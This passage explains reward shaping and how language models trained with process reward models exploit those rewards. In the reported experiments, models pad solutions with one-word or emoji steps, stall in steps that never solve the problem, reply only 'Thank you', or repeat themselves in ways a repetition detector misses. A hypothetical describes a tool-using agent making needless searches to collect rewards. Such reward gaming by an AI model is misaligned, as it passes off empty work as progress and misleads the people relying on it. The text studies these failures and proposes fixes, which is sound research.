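Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so its only benefit is faster learning. Wiewiora compares a Q-learner that receives the extra rewards with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to each estimate Q(s, a). If both learn from the same experience, every update changes their estimates by the same amount, so the estimates always differ by Φ(s). Most learners choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, and adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the comparison, so two such learners behave identically. For a learner with a table of estimates, Wiewiora therefore recommends adding the potential to the initial estimates instead of changing the rewards.

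The equivalence also shows that setting the potential too low in the wrong places can greatly slow exploration, although it never changes which policy is best. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks with a goal, in which initial estimates below the true values can make the time to find the goal exponential in the number of states and actions. Optimistic estimates keep that time polynomial in tasks without random moves.

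The ideal potential is the best value V* itself, which makes every state of the shaped problem worth 0. A designer who knew V* wouldn't need to learn, but can approximate it. For a grid where each step costs 1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, Klassen reports that Ng and colleagues used minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second grid the agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. With n flags collected, the potential there is

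Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. The agent can't earn this increase twice, because the state records how many flags it has and the number never falls.

### Language models that pad their reasoning

A language model can repeatedly collect rewards for reasoning steps, even though its text never returns to an earlier state. In practice, these rewards come from a process reward model, a learned model that scores each step.

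Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used the PPO algorithm to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. The model received a success reward for a correct final answer and, in some experiments, a score for each step from a process reward model. To train the process reward model, they had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and labelled the step correct if any completion reached the right answer. The scores lie between 0 and 1.

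The model learned to pad its solutions. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote a few very short steps with scores from 0.98 down to 0.93, then kept adding steps of a single word or an emoji, for a total return of about 146. Each step can add at most 1, and a correct answer added 5 in the main experiments, so a return that high requires more than 140 steps.

The last steps scored only 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13, so the reward model rated the nonsense lower than real reasoning, just as the imitation classifier rated loitering lower than the expert's steps. The mistake was to add up scores that are never negative. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by inserting meaningless or repeated steps into finished solutions, which raised the total score far above the original solution's.

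Two common corrections also failed some of these tests. Dividing the sum by the number of steps keeps the score bounded, but repeating a highly rated last sentence raises the average. Subtracting a fixed penalty per step still rewarded padding because the penalty was too small, so adding a step that scored above it raised the total.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the process reward. Write c_k for the score of step k in a solution with K steps. The Clip formula uses a threshold η and gives step k the reward

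min(c_k − η, 0).

No step can now earn a positive reward, so the process rewards of a solution add up to at most 0, whatever its length. With η = 0.5, a step that scores 0.98 gets 0, and the three nonsense steps above get −0.30, −0.38 and −0.37.

The Delta formula gives step k the reward c_k − c_{k+1}. The second-to-last step gets its full score c_{K−1}, and the last step gets no process reward. From step k onwards, the sum is

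(c_k − c_{k+1}) + (c_{k+1} − c_{k+2}) + … + c_{K−1} = c_k.

The process rewards sum to the initial score, c₁, because they telescope as in potential-based shaping, but with the opposite sign. The whole solution therefore earns c₁, which is at most 1, plus the success reward.

The bounded total doesn't fully describe what the model learns, because each update adjusts step k according to the return from that step onwards, which is c_k plus the success reward. Each step thus gets credit for its own score and the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps. If training maximised the total exactly, scores after the first step would have no influence, because they cancel.

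This suggests that Delta alone can still leave an incentive to write nonsense steps. Suppose a solution is missing only its last step. Writing that step now gives a return equal to the success reward. Writing a nonsense step with a score of 0.2 first raises the return by 0.2, as long as the final answer stays correct. The same comparison then favours writing another nonsense step. Applying Clip before Delta removes the incentive because it caps the nonsense step's score at 0.

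Gao and colleagues compared the rewards on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model always picks its most likely next token (greedy) and when it samples.

| Reward in training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success and process scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
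| Success and normalised process scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Success and normalised process scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Success and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training on the sum of the raw scores cut the model's greedy accuracy to less than half its untrained level within one pass through the data. Clip and Delta prevented this collapse, but the combination improved greedy accuracy by less than one point over the success reward alone. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination raised greedy accuracy on MATH by 0.2 to 0.9 points in five cases and lowered it by 0.4 points in the sixth. These experiments are strong evidence that unbounded sums do harm, but they only weakly support using process rewards once the sum is bounded.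 A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), likewise finds that rewards for the final answer can outperform process rewards in this kind of training.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) values a solution by the lowest score among its steps instead of the sum. Researchers often already use the minimum when a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, so this makes training match that use. The return is the worst step's score for every step up to and including that one, and 0 for later steps, because they no longer affect the minimum.

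The return then always lies within the range of a single score, however long the solution is, and an extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by a weighted average in which a step with score c has a weight proportional to exp(−c/T), with T = 0.1. Extra steps can therefore raise the return a little. For example, adding ten steps with a score of 0.6 after one with 0.5 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.58. However many steps are added, the average cannot exceed the highest score.

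They trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual steps and used it to train three language models on about 8,000 problems. With the usual sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, training remained stable over the first 200 steps. The next table gives the best results for the same model. The combined method checked the final answer for only a tenth of the problems.

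| Reward in training | AMC23 | Average of the other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Final answers only | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Minimum of process scores only | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Both | 82.5 | 46.0 |

Cheng and colleagues highlight the combined method's average of 53.3 over all five benchmarks, about 5 points above training on final answers, but nearly all of that lead comes from AMC23. They also report an average of 49.3 for process scores alone, although the five results they list average 48.3, the same as for final answers. On the other two models, the combined method leads training on final answers by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so it seems to help. The clearer benefit is speed, since training with process scores needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

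Bounding the return did not end the exploitation of the reward model. Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds:

- Under the sum, the model wrote steps that thought about the problem and never solved it, because thinking steps had higher scores than attempts at a solution.
- With an unsuitable baseline (the average that training subtracts from each return), solutions with more steps did worse, and the model put everything into a single enormous step.
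- With the minimum and no checks of final answers, the model eventually replied "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.

The third kind results from using the minimum. An extra step can lower the score but never raise it, so the safest solution is a single harmless sentence, such as "Thank you". The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for that sentence doesn't reflect that nothing follows. This eventually happened in every run that relied on process scores alone, in one case at training step 270. Checking some of the final answers prevented it, because a solution like "Thank you" fails the check.

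Repetition also returned in one experiment when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process scores. At step 361, the checker began accepting some long and highly repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed four steps later. Giving such solutions a reward of 0 instead of 1 helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

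Agents that use tools can also find profitable cycles. If each valid search earns a reward of 0.1 and completing the task earns 1, eleven needless searches earn more than completing the task. Each search lengthens the transcript but can leave the database and the result unchanged, so the agent is in a cycle in every respect that matters to the user. Liu and colleagues describe TGPO, a training method for web agents whose process rewards reflect progress on subgoals and detect redundant actions.

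### Paying each reward only once

A designer can also remove the profitable cycle by giving each bonus only the first time the agent earns it. The total from n bonuses is then at most their sum, however long the agent runs and whatever the discount factor. If the boat's targets had never reappeared, circling in the lagoon would have earned nothing after the first lap.

The reward for a move now depends on what the agent has already collected, so the state must include that information. In the two rooms with b = −1, suppose the move from A to B gives 2 the first time and 0 afterwards. A learner that stores only the room, and has always left B at once, values A at 2 + 10 = 12. It therefore values going back from B at −1 + 12 = 11, which is more than the 10 for leaving. But the second move to B gives 0, so going back is actually worth −1 + 0 + 10 = 9. If the state also records whether the agent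 has collected the 2, the learner can value A at 12 before collecting it and at 10 afterwards. It then values going back at 9, so it leaves.

Each bonus needs one such record, so n bonuses can multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ, which is more than a billion for thirty bonuses. If the agent must collect the bonuses in a fixed order, the state only needs to include how many it has collected. The four flags then require five possible counts, rather than the 16 combinations required if the agent could collect them in any order.

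Planning can also become computationally hard when states give rewards only on the first visit and the agent has a tight move limit or cannot revisit states. Suppose each of n states gives a reward of 1 on the first visit, and the agent has just enough moves to visit each state once. It can collect every reward only if some route visits every state without a repeat. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-hard, and finding the longest path without revisits is NP-hard for the same reason. If the agent can get from any state to any other and has unlimited time without penalty, it can visit them all.

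A once-only bonus also changes the objective, which potential-based shaping avoids. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 5 for collecting an item, but the detour to reach it reduces its other rewards by 3. The agent takes the detour even if the item contributes nothing to the task. If the designer instead raises the potential from 0 to 5 when the agent collects the item, and returns it to 0 at the end, an undiscounted agent gains 5 on the detour and loses 5 on finishing, so it takes the detour only if the original rewards justify it.

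For text, the designer has to decide what counts as the same step. Rewarding only steps with new wording encourages the model to paraphrase earlier ones. A test that also counts similar steps as the same may give no reward for a second calculation that is necessary but resembles the first.
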